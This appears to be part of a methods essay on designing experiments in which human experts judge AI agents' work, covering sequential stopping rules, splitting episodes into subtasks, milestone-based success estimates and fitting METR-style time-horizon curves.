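*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) reports that the intervals in a well-constructed confidence sequence are less than twice as wide as ordinary ones over a very large range of sample sizes. But intervals twice as wide can require four times as much data for the same precision. If a team knows it will never judge more than 100 episodes, a group sequential design is usually better, because a confidence sequence widens the intervals to cover sample sizes the team will never reach. A confidence sequence is more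 useful for continuous monitoring, such as when a company keeps measuring how often its reviewers miss planted faults.

Teams that combine expert and automated grades need the same protection if they want to stop early. *CELEUS* (2026) notes that methods that choose informative episodes generally produce intervals that are not valid when results are checked repeatedly. It develops intervals that remain valid and also use automated predictions.

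### Savings in AI evaluation

Robot trials are the closest comparison to expert judging, because a person often has to reset the scene after each one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of robot control programs. In a towel-folding task, one program succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and the other in 92%. Three sequential methods would have detected the difference after 17 to 23 trials of each program. When the success rates were closer, at 59% and 68% or 68% and 76%, none of the methods produced a decision in 100 trials. Most oversight experiments test for differences closer in size to these smaller ones.

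The study also shows that a test with no maximum number of trials can need more of them. In one simulated task where the two programs succeeded 40% and 56% of the time, a test that remains valid indefinitely needed 192 trials of each program, while a test planned for at most 500 needed 131.

Scoring partial credit can let a study stop earlier. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed trials that had recorded how many steps of a task each robot completed. On real robots, sequential tests saved 16% to 25% of the trials with pass-or-fail scores and about 45% with partial credit. On two tasks, the tests reached no decision after 50 trials of each program with pass-or-fail scores, but reached one after 36 or fewer with partial credit. But a robot may complete more steps on average without finishing more tasks, and a judge with an assistant may find more faults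 without making better decisions about what to accept.

The largest reported savings come from automated evaluations with a lot of cheap data. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's method to existing results from a benchmark of 14,400 examples. The method usually saved at least 60% of the examples when two models differed by more than 2 points, but typically needed all of them when the difference was less than 1.2 points. The first check came after 600 examples, three times the total number of judgments in the 400-hour example. Arviv and colleagues suggest using the method for human annotation too, but didn't test this.

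*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that Wald's test cut the number of runs needed to test AI agents by 78%. The whole evaluation had 7,605 runs and cost $227, about 3 cents per run. At that price, it hardly matters if an unlucky study takes twice as many runs as planned.

Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes an AISI tool that stops an evaluation once its estimate is precise enough, whether or not it shows a significant difference. He ran nine evaluations to the end, each with about 2,000 planned trials, and found that the tool would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. Its main rule requires a 97% interval less than 5 points wide. With independent right-or-wrong verdicts and an accuracy near 50%, that would take about 1,900 judgments, so a 200-judgment study would not meet it. A second rule stops the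 evaluation when the interval has almost stopped narrowing, which can leave it wide. Pilditch expects smaller designs to save less. He also found in simulations that intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

### Stopping within an episode

A judge can also stop reading an episode at the first disqualifying fault, as evaluators did for the Remote Labor Index. Once the engineer finds that the invoice export lets staff see other people's customers, the verdict is settled. Calling a third judge only when the first two disagree also saves time, because two matching verdicts already settle the result.

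Suppose that a judge goes through *n* requirements and each has an independent probability θ of revealing a disqualifying fault. The average number of requirements checked, as given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Average sample number*, is

[1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ] / θ.

If the export has 20 requirements that take 6 minutes each, a full check takes 2 hours. With θ at 10%, the judge checks 8.8 requirements on average and finishes in 53 minutes. With θ at 3%, the average is 15.2 requirements and 91 minutes. Good episodes always take the full 2 hours.

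The savings in an experiment are smaller because judges also miss faults. Suppose half of the episodes are good and each of the others has one disqualifying fault, which is equally likely to be at any of the 20 requirements. If judges recognise the fault and stop there 60% of the time, and otherwise read to the end, a judgment takes 103 minutes on average. The 400 hours then cover 233 judgments instead of 200. Judges can save more time by starting with the requirements that are quick to check or most likely to fail.

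However, the team loses information about severity. An export with one disabled test gets the same verdict as one that also corrupts invoices, and nobody knows what was in the unread part. The team also loses the partial scores that made early stopping more effective in the robot trials.

Judging times also become hard to compare, because they depend on where the fault is and on the judge's verdict. A judge who rejects good work after ten minutes because of a false alarm appears very efficient. An assistant that causes more false alarms could therefore seem to save time while making judges less accurate. The team can reduce this problem by having judges note when they first decide to reject and then finish a random fifth of the episodes anyway. Those episodes provide severity scores and comparable times.

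### What early stopping costs

A study that stops early usually overestimates the benefit of assistance, because it has stopped after some lucky results. In the example with Wald's test, assistance wins 75% of the differing verdicts on average. In studies that conclude assistance helps, the measured share averages 83%, compared with 78% for significant results from the fixed test with 23 differing verdicts. If a quarter of episodes have differing verdicts, the studies using Wald's test would report an average benefit of about 16 points, when the true benefit is 12.5. A study that ends after seven straight wins would report 25 points, twice the true benefit.

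*Sequential methods and trial protocols* reports a simulation with ten looks at the data and a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations. Trials with significant results measured an average effect of 0.53, and the others 0.23. The average over all trials was 0.45, which is still too high, so publishing every result doesn't remove the bias if readers weight all studies equally. Weighting studies by size removes most of it, according to *Sequential Analysis*, because the exaggerated results come from the smaller studies.

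Ordinary confidence intervals and p-values are also wrong after early stopping, because they don't account for the earlier looks at the data. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (Robertson, Choodari‐Oskooei and colleagues, 2022) reviews ways to correct the point estimates. Teams should report the corrected and uncorrected estimates, the stopping rule and the number of looks.

Stopping a study once its main question is settled leaves less data for its other questions. Suppose a study stops after 28 episodes, half of them bad, and the assisted judges have accepted 4 of the 14 bad ones. The exact confidence interval for their false positive rate runs from 8% to 58%. If they had instead accepted 14 of 50 bad episodes in a study of 100, the interval would run from 16% to 42%. A team may therefore want to require a minimum number of bad episodes before stopping. It also needs enough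 judgments to estimate how judging time and the benefit of assistance vary between people.

Stopping a study early saves money only if the team doesn't have to pay in full for the expert hours it cancels. Stopping after 68 of the 100 episodes leaves 128 hours unused, worth $12,800 at $100 an hour. If the experts' contracts guarantee half pay for cancelled work, the saving is $6,400, and if they guarantee full pay, it is zero. There may also be little judging left to cancel. If 20 engineers each make ten judgments in the same two weeks, most of the judging may be finished before the first reference verdicts are ready. A team can hire its experts in three waves and look at the results after each, or agree with them in advance that any leftover hours will go to testing a second assistant.

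## A few long episodes or many short subtasks

In the 400-hour example, judging a whole episode takes 2 hours. If the team splits the work into subtasks that take 15 minutes each to judge, the same 400 hours cover 1,600 judgments. For the invoice export, one subtask might be the permission rule, another the file format, and a third what happens when a customer has no invoices. Each subtask has its own requirement and verdict, unlike sampled segments, which cut the trajectory at arbitrary points.

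### What 1,600 short judgments are worth

Suppose the judgments cover 20 subtasks from each of 80 episodes, with 40 episodes in each condition. Verdicts on the same episode tend to be similar because the subtasks share a codebase and an agent run. If their correlation is 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, and the 1,600 judgments are equivalent to about 333 independent ones. The minimum detectable effect is then 15 points, compared with 20 for whole episodes. A team that ignored the correlation would incorrectly calculate the minimum detectable effect as 7 points.

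| Correlation within an episode | Equivalent independent judgments | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 | 7 points |
| 0.05 | 821 | 10 points |
| 0.1 | 552 | 12 points |
| 0.2 | 333 | 15 points |
| 0.4 | 186 | 21 points |
| 1 | 80 | 31 points |

At a correlation of about 0.37, the subtasks are equivalent to 200 independent judgments and no longer have an advantage. Cutting the same 80 episodes into smaller pieces wouldn't help much. At a correlation of 0.2, for example, the subtasks can never be equivalent to more than 400 independent judgments, however many pieces there are.

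Taking fewer subtasks from more episodes is more effective, but judges need time to learn what each task is about. If starting on an episode costs *c*ₛ, each subtask costs *c*ⱼ and the correlation is ρ, the best number of subtasks per episode is

√[(*c*ₛ/*c*ⱼ) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

With 30 minutes of background reading per episode, 15 minutes per subtask and a correlation of 0.2, the best number of subtasks per episode is √(2 × 4), or about 3. The 400 hours then cover 320 episodes and 960 subtasks, equivalent to about 686 independent judgments. With 20 subtasks per episode, the same hours cover about 1,450 subtasks, but these are equivalent to only 303 independent judgments. A $50 agent run costs as much as half an hour of an expert's time at $100 an hour. Including it raises the best number of subtasks per episode to 4.

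These figures leave out the correlation between verdicts by the same judge. Five judges per condition would also be too few for subtasks, for the reasons given earlier. However, short sessions make it easier to recruit more judges, because an expert with one free hour couldn't finish a whole episode but can judge two subtasks after the background reading.

### What the pieces leave out

Some faults come from how subtasks fit together. Suppose one part of the export stores amounts in cents and another reads them as dollars. Each part may meet its own requirement, but every total is wrong by a factor of 100. Twenty subtasks form 190 pairs that could conflict, and judges who see one subtask at a time check none of them.

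Errors also carry over from one part of the task to the next. If the agent takes "their own customers" to mean everyone in the same sales region, it may write the permission rule, the tests and the documentation to match. The tests then look fine to anyone who judges them as a separate subtask. Other choices cause problems only later. For example, an agent might copy each customer's address into a new table, where it will be out of date once the customer moves.

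*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls a task long-horizon if success depends heavily on keeping track of earlier work, respecting dependencies between steps, or recovering from problems. In its example, an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two changed anything outside the run. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. A judge who saw only the step that sent the message would need information from earlier in the run to know who should have received it.

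How much is lost by splitting a task depends on the size of the pieces. Cotra argues that a one-hour task such as debugging a failing test is nearly impossible to divide, because each action depends on everything before it. The parts of an eight-hour task are somewhat easier to separate but still affect one another, while a month-long project divides fairly well. If she is right, subtasks are a better substitute for very long work than for the invoice export, whose 20 pieces would each represent about 24 minutes of building. She doubts that even big projects divide completely, and says that splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs the overview might itself take two months.

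Subtasks also change the judge's job. An engineer who spends two hours judging one change gets tired and has to remember in the second hour what the first files did. Fifteen-minute judgments remove most of this difficulty, but they also remove any benefit from an assistant that helps people keep an overview. They can also make an assistant look better than it would on long tasks, since the AI models Sun and colleagues tested did better in short sessions than in long ones.

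Suppose the right verdict depends on how parts fit together in 30% of episodes, and that the assistant lowers accuracy by 10 points on these and raises it by 15 points on the rest. Subtasks would show a benefit of 15 points, but the benefit on whole episodes is 7.5, so the subtask result is biased by 7.5 points. The standard error is about 5.5 points with subtasks and 7.1 with whole episodes. Combining the subtask standard error with the bias gives a typical error of √(5.5² + 7.5²), or 9.3 points, when the subtask result is used as an estimate for whole episodes. A bias of 4.5 points would cancel the gain in precision.

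### Multiplying subtask success rates

Researchers have tried to calculate results for long tasks from short ones. The simplest method multiplies success rates. In the model that *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes, a task has *n* independent steps and the agent gets each one wrong with probability ε, so it completes the task with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

An agent that gets 1% of steps wrong completes a 69-step task half the time. If it halves its error rate, it can complete a 138-step task half the time.

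Multiplying subtask acceptance rates can underestimate or overestimate the share of episodes that are acceptable. Suppose that experts find 97% of an agent's subtasks acceptable. If each episode has 20 subtasks and faults are independent, 0.97²⁰, or 54%, of episodes would have no faulty subtask. But faults often cluster, because one misunderstanding can spoil several subtasks. If the faults were concentrated in as few episodes as possible, 97% of episodes would have none. The share of acceptable episodes could also be below 54% if individually acceptable subtasks sometimes conflict.

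It is also imprecise. With 800 independent judgments, the 95% interval for the subtask rate is about 96% to 98%. Multiplying that rate across the subtasks in an episode widens the interval to about 42% to 70% for whole episodes.

Multiplying judges' accuracy makes even less sense. If judges wrongly reject 5% of sound subtasks, a rule that accepts an episode only when all 20 subtasks pass would reject 64% of good episodes. An engineer who reviews the whole change can check a doubtful part against the rest and would probably do much better.

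### Milestones

A more careful way to multiply success rates allows each step to depend on the previous ones. Mary Phuong and colleagues used it in 2024 to estimate AI agents' success rates on dangerous tasks that they almost never completed in full. They divided each task into milestones and started the agent at each one as if it had completed everything before. They then estimated the success rate for the whole task by multiplying the success rates for the milestones, each conditional on having reached the previous milestone.

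Testing short subtasks can give a more precise estimate of a low success rate than running full episodes. If a task has four milestones and the agent passes each one 30% of the time, its true success rate is 0.8%. In 100 full attempts, the agent has a 44% chance of never succeeding, and the standard error is larger than the rate itself. With 25 attempts at each milestone, the standard error falls to about 65% of the rate, and the attempts are shorter.

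Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten tasks, mostly with GPT-4o. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and took 100 samples per milestone. When a full run counted as a success only if the agent got every milestone right in the prescribed order, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for just one task. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it because agents had reached the right answer by skipping a milestone or completing the milestones in a different order. Højmark and colleagues had chosen highly sequential tasks, which favour the method, so they expect a larger bias in work such as debugging a big codebase.

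Phuong and colleagues also estimated success rates for tasks on which the agent failed at some milestone. In their method, an expert reads several possible next actions, ordered from most to least probable under the model, and picks the first that seems to make progress. Each choice multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/[i(i + 1)], where *i* is the position of the chosen action. Picking the first action halves the estimate, so ten such choices give 1 in 1,024, even though the agent may have needed no help. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were too low on every task and correlated only weakly with the true rates. The method also takes a lot of expert time.

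The models in that study are now old, but its reasoning about bias applies to any agent. If an oversight team gave judges one milestone at a time and started each milestone from a correct solution, the judges would also never see the consequences of earlier mistakes in later work. Those consequences are among the faults that judges of long work most need to notice.

### Fitting success against task length

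METR's time horizons use a different approach, which doesn't require splitting tasks. Agents attempt separate tasks of many lengths, and researchers fit a curve to the results. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the curve is logistic. If *t* is the time a person needs and *p* the agent's chance of success, it amounts to

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β.

Here *h* is the time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares this curve with exponential decay, which follows from multiplying the success probabilities of independent steps and has no steepness parameter. The table shows both curves for an agent with a one-hour time horizon, with β set to 1.

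| Task length | Exponential curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 33% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 11% |

Telling 84% from 80% would take roughly 700 independent results on 15-minute tasks. Either curve could therefore fit the data well in a study with only short tasks, and the resulting estimate for eight-hour tasks could be off by a factor of nearly 30.

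METR had relatively few long tasks to constrain its curve. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimated horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes, and the 95% interval narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729. However, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 also fell from 165 days to 131, and METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

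Adding more tasks was enough only for a short time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the enlarged set as nearly saturated, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure", even though it added tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America.

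When long tasks are scarce, results on short tasks can move the estimate for long ones. METR (2026) changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which raised the predicted success rate on long tasks. In the same analysis, leaving out publicly available tasks lowered the horizon to about 7 hours, mainly because of five machine learning tasks. Failures on longer tasks can also lower the estimate for shorter ones. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had a fitted horizon of 59 minutes, because it failed every task lasting two to four hours.

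Repeated attempts at each task don't make up for having too few tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that an agent's attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. They also found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rises steadily outside that range. They see no reason to assume that tasks longer than the current ones will follow the same trend.

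Even a clear relationship between task length and success may not be due to length. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) evaluated eight models on 120 tasks and found lower success on longer ones, but cautions that longer tasks may also involve more searching or stricter safety constraints.

An oversight team could fit judges' accuracy against task length in the same way, except that if half of the episodes are good, the curve should level off at 50%, the accuracy of guessing, instead of falling to zero. The team also has to decide how to divide its judging hours between short and long tasks. If judging takes a quarter of the working time, 100 hours cover 400 judgments of one-hour tasks but only 50 of eight-hour tasks. With accuracy around 70%, the margin of error is about 4 points for the one-hour tasks and 13 for the eight-hour ones, so the curve is again least certain for long tasks, which matter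 most.

### When subtasks are enough

These problems usually affect comparisons between methods less than estimates of how well any one method works. METR (2026) reports that error bars are somewhat smaller for comparisons between AI models than for a single model's time horizon, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

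Subtasks are therefore a reasonable way to compare many versions of an assistant. Suppose a team has five versions and 200 hours. Different judges can assess 160 subtasks, four from each of 40 episodes, with all five versions. If the verdicts with any two versions differ on a quarter of subtasks, and the correlation within episodes is 0.2, the team can detect a difference of 14 points between two versions. With whole episodes, the same hours would cover only 20 episodes per version, and the minimum detectable effect would be 31 points. (Both figures leave out the time judges need to read the background.)

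A claim that reviewers can oversee eight-hour work has to be tested on tasks of that length. METR's maintainers showed that code can pass every automated test and still be unfit to merge. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a larger example of benchmark results that don't carry over to real work. Naam calculated that time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, at 80% success, were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. He converted scores on another capability index to get the extrapolated horizons, so part of the gap may come from the conversion.

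Most teams can't gather enough data to support claims of very high reliability. METR estimates that measuring the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The same arithmetic applies to a claim that reviewers catch 99% of bad changes. Even if reviewers caught all 300 bad episodes in a study, the 95% interval for the share they miss would extend to about 1%, and the judging would take 600 hours.

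### Checking the ranking on long episodes

A mixed design uses subtasks to choose between methods and long episodes to test the choice. After the 200 hours on subtasks, the team has another 200 hours, enough to judge 50 whole episodes with each of the two best versions. Suppose version A beat version B by 10 points on subtasks, and the team wants to know whether B is better on whole episodes.

The table assumes that the verdicts with A and B differ on a quarter of episodes. It shows how often B would come out ahead (counting ties as half) if it really were better, and how often a 10-point advantage for B would be statistically significant.

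| Long episodes judged with both versions | Judging time | B ahead, if better by 5 points | B ahead, if better by 10 points | Significant, if better by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 hours | 67% | 82% | 14% |
| 50 | 200 hours | 76% | 93% | 29% |
| 100 | 400 hours | 84% | 98% | 52% |
| 200 | 800 hours | 92% | over 99% | 81% |

If B is better by 10 points on whole episodes, reversing the subtask ranking, B will usually come out ahead in a sample of 50 episodes, but 50 are too few to prove the reversal. If the subtask ranking is right and A is also better by 10 points on whole episodes, B will still come out ahead 7% of the time. That false alarm rate is tolerable if a false alarm only leads the team to collect more long episodes before choosing. With 20 episodes, the rate would be 18%.

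The team can also test whether the subtask and whole-episode results disagree, which is easier than proving that B is better. If A leads by 10 points on subtasks and B leads by 10 points on whole episodes, the gap is 20 points, with a standard error of about 8.7 points at the sample sizes above. The test would detect this disagreement about 64% of the time. A non-significant result wouldn't show that subtasks are a good substitute for whole episodes, because the 95% interval for the gap would extend about 17 points either side of the estimate.

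A's lead will probably shrink on whole episodes even if subtasks work perfectly. The team chose A because it scored highest, and the highest scorer has usually been a little lucky. If all five versions were equally good, the top scorer would still be about 4 points above the average by chance. So a lead that falls from 10 points on subtasks to 6 on whole episodes is no reason to distrust subtasks.

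The choice of long episodes matters as much as their number. If 10% of bad episodes contain a fault that a judge can find only by comparing distant parts of the episode, a random set with 25 bad episodes will include two or three with such a fault. The team can include more of these episodes and weight the results to reflect how common they are. It should also report them separately, because they are the most likely source of a reversal.

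Judges of long episodes can give their overall verdict first and then mark each requirement as met or not. METR notes that continuous scores can be much more efficient statistically than pass-or-fail ones, although intermediate results are hard to score unless checking them takes little effort. Here it should take little extra effort, because the judge has already read the work. If the requirement marks favour A and the overall verdicts favour B, the subtasks probably left out something that matters for the whole. If both favour B, the cause is more likely the judge's fatigue, the longer material or a difference between the two sets of episodes.
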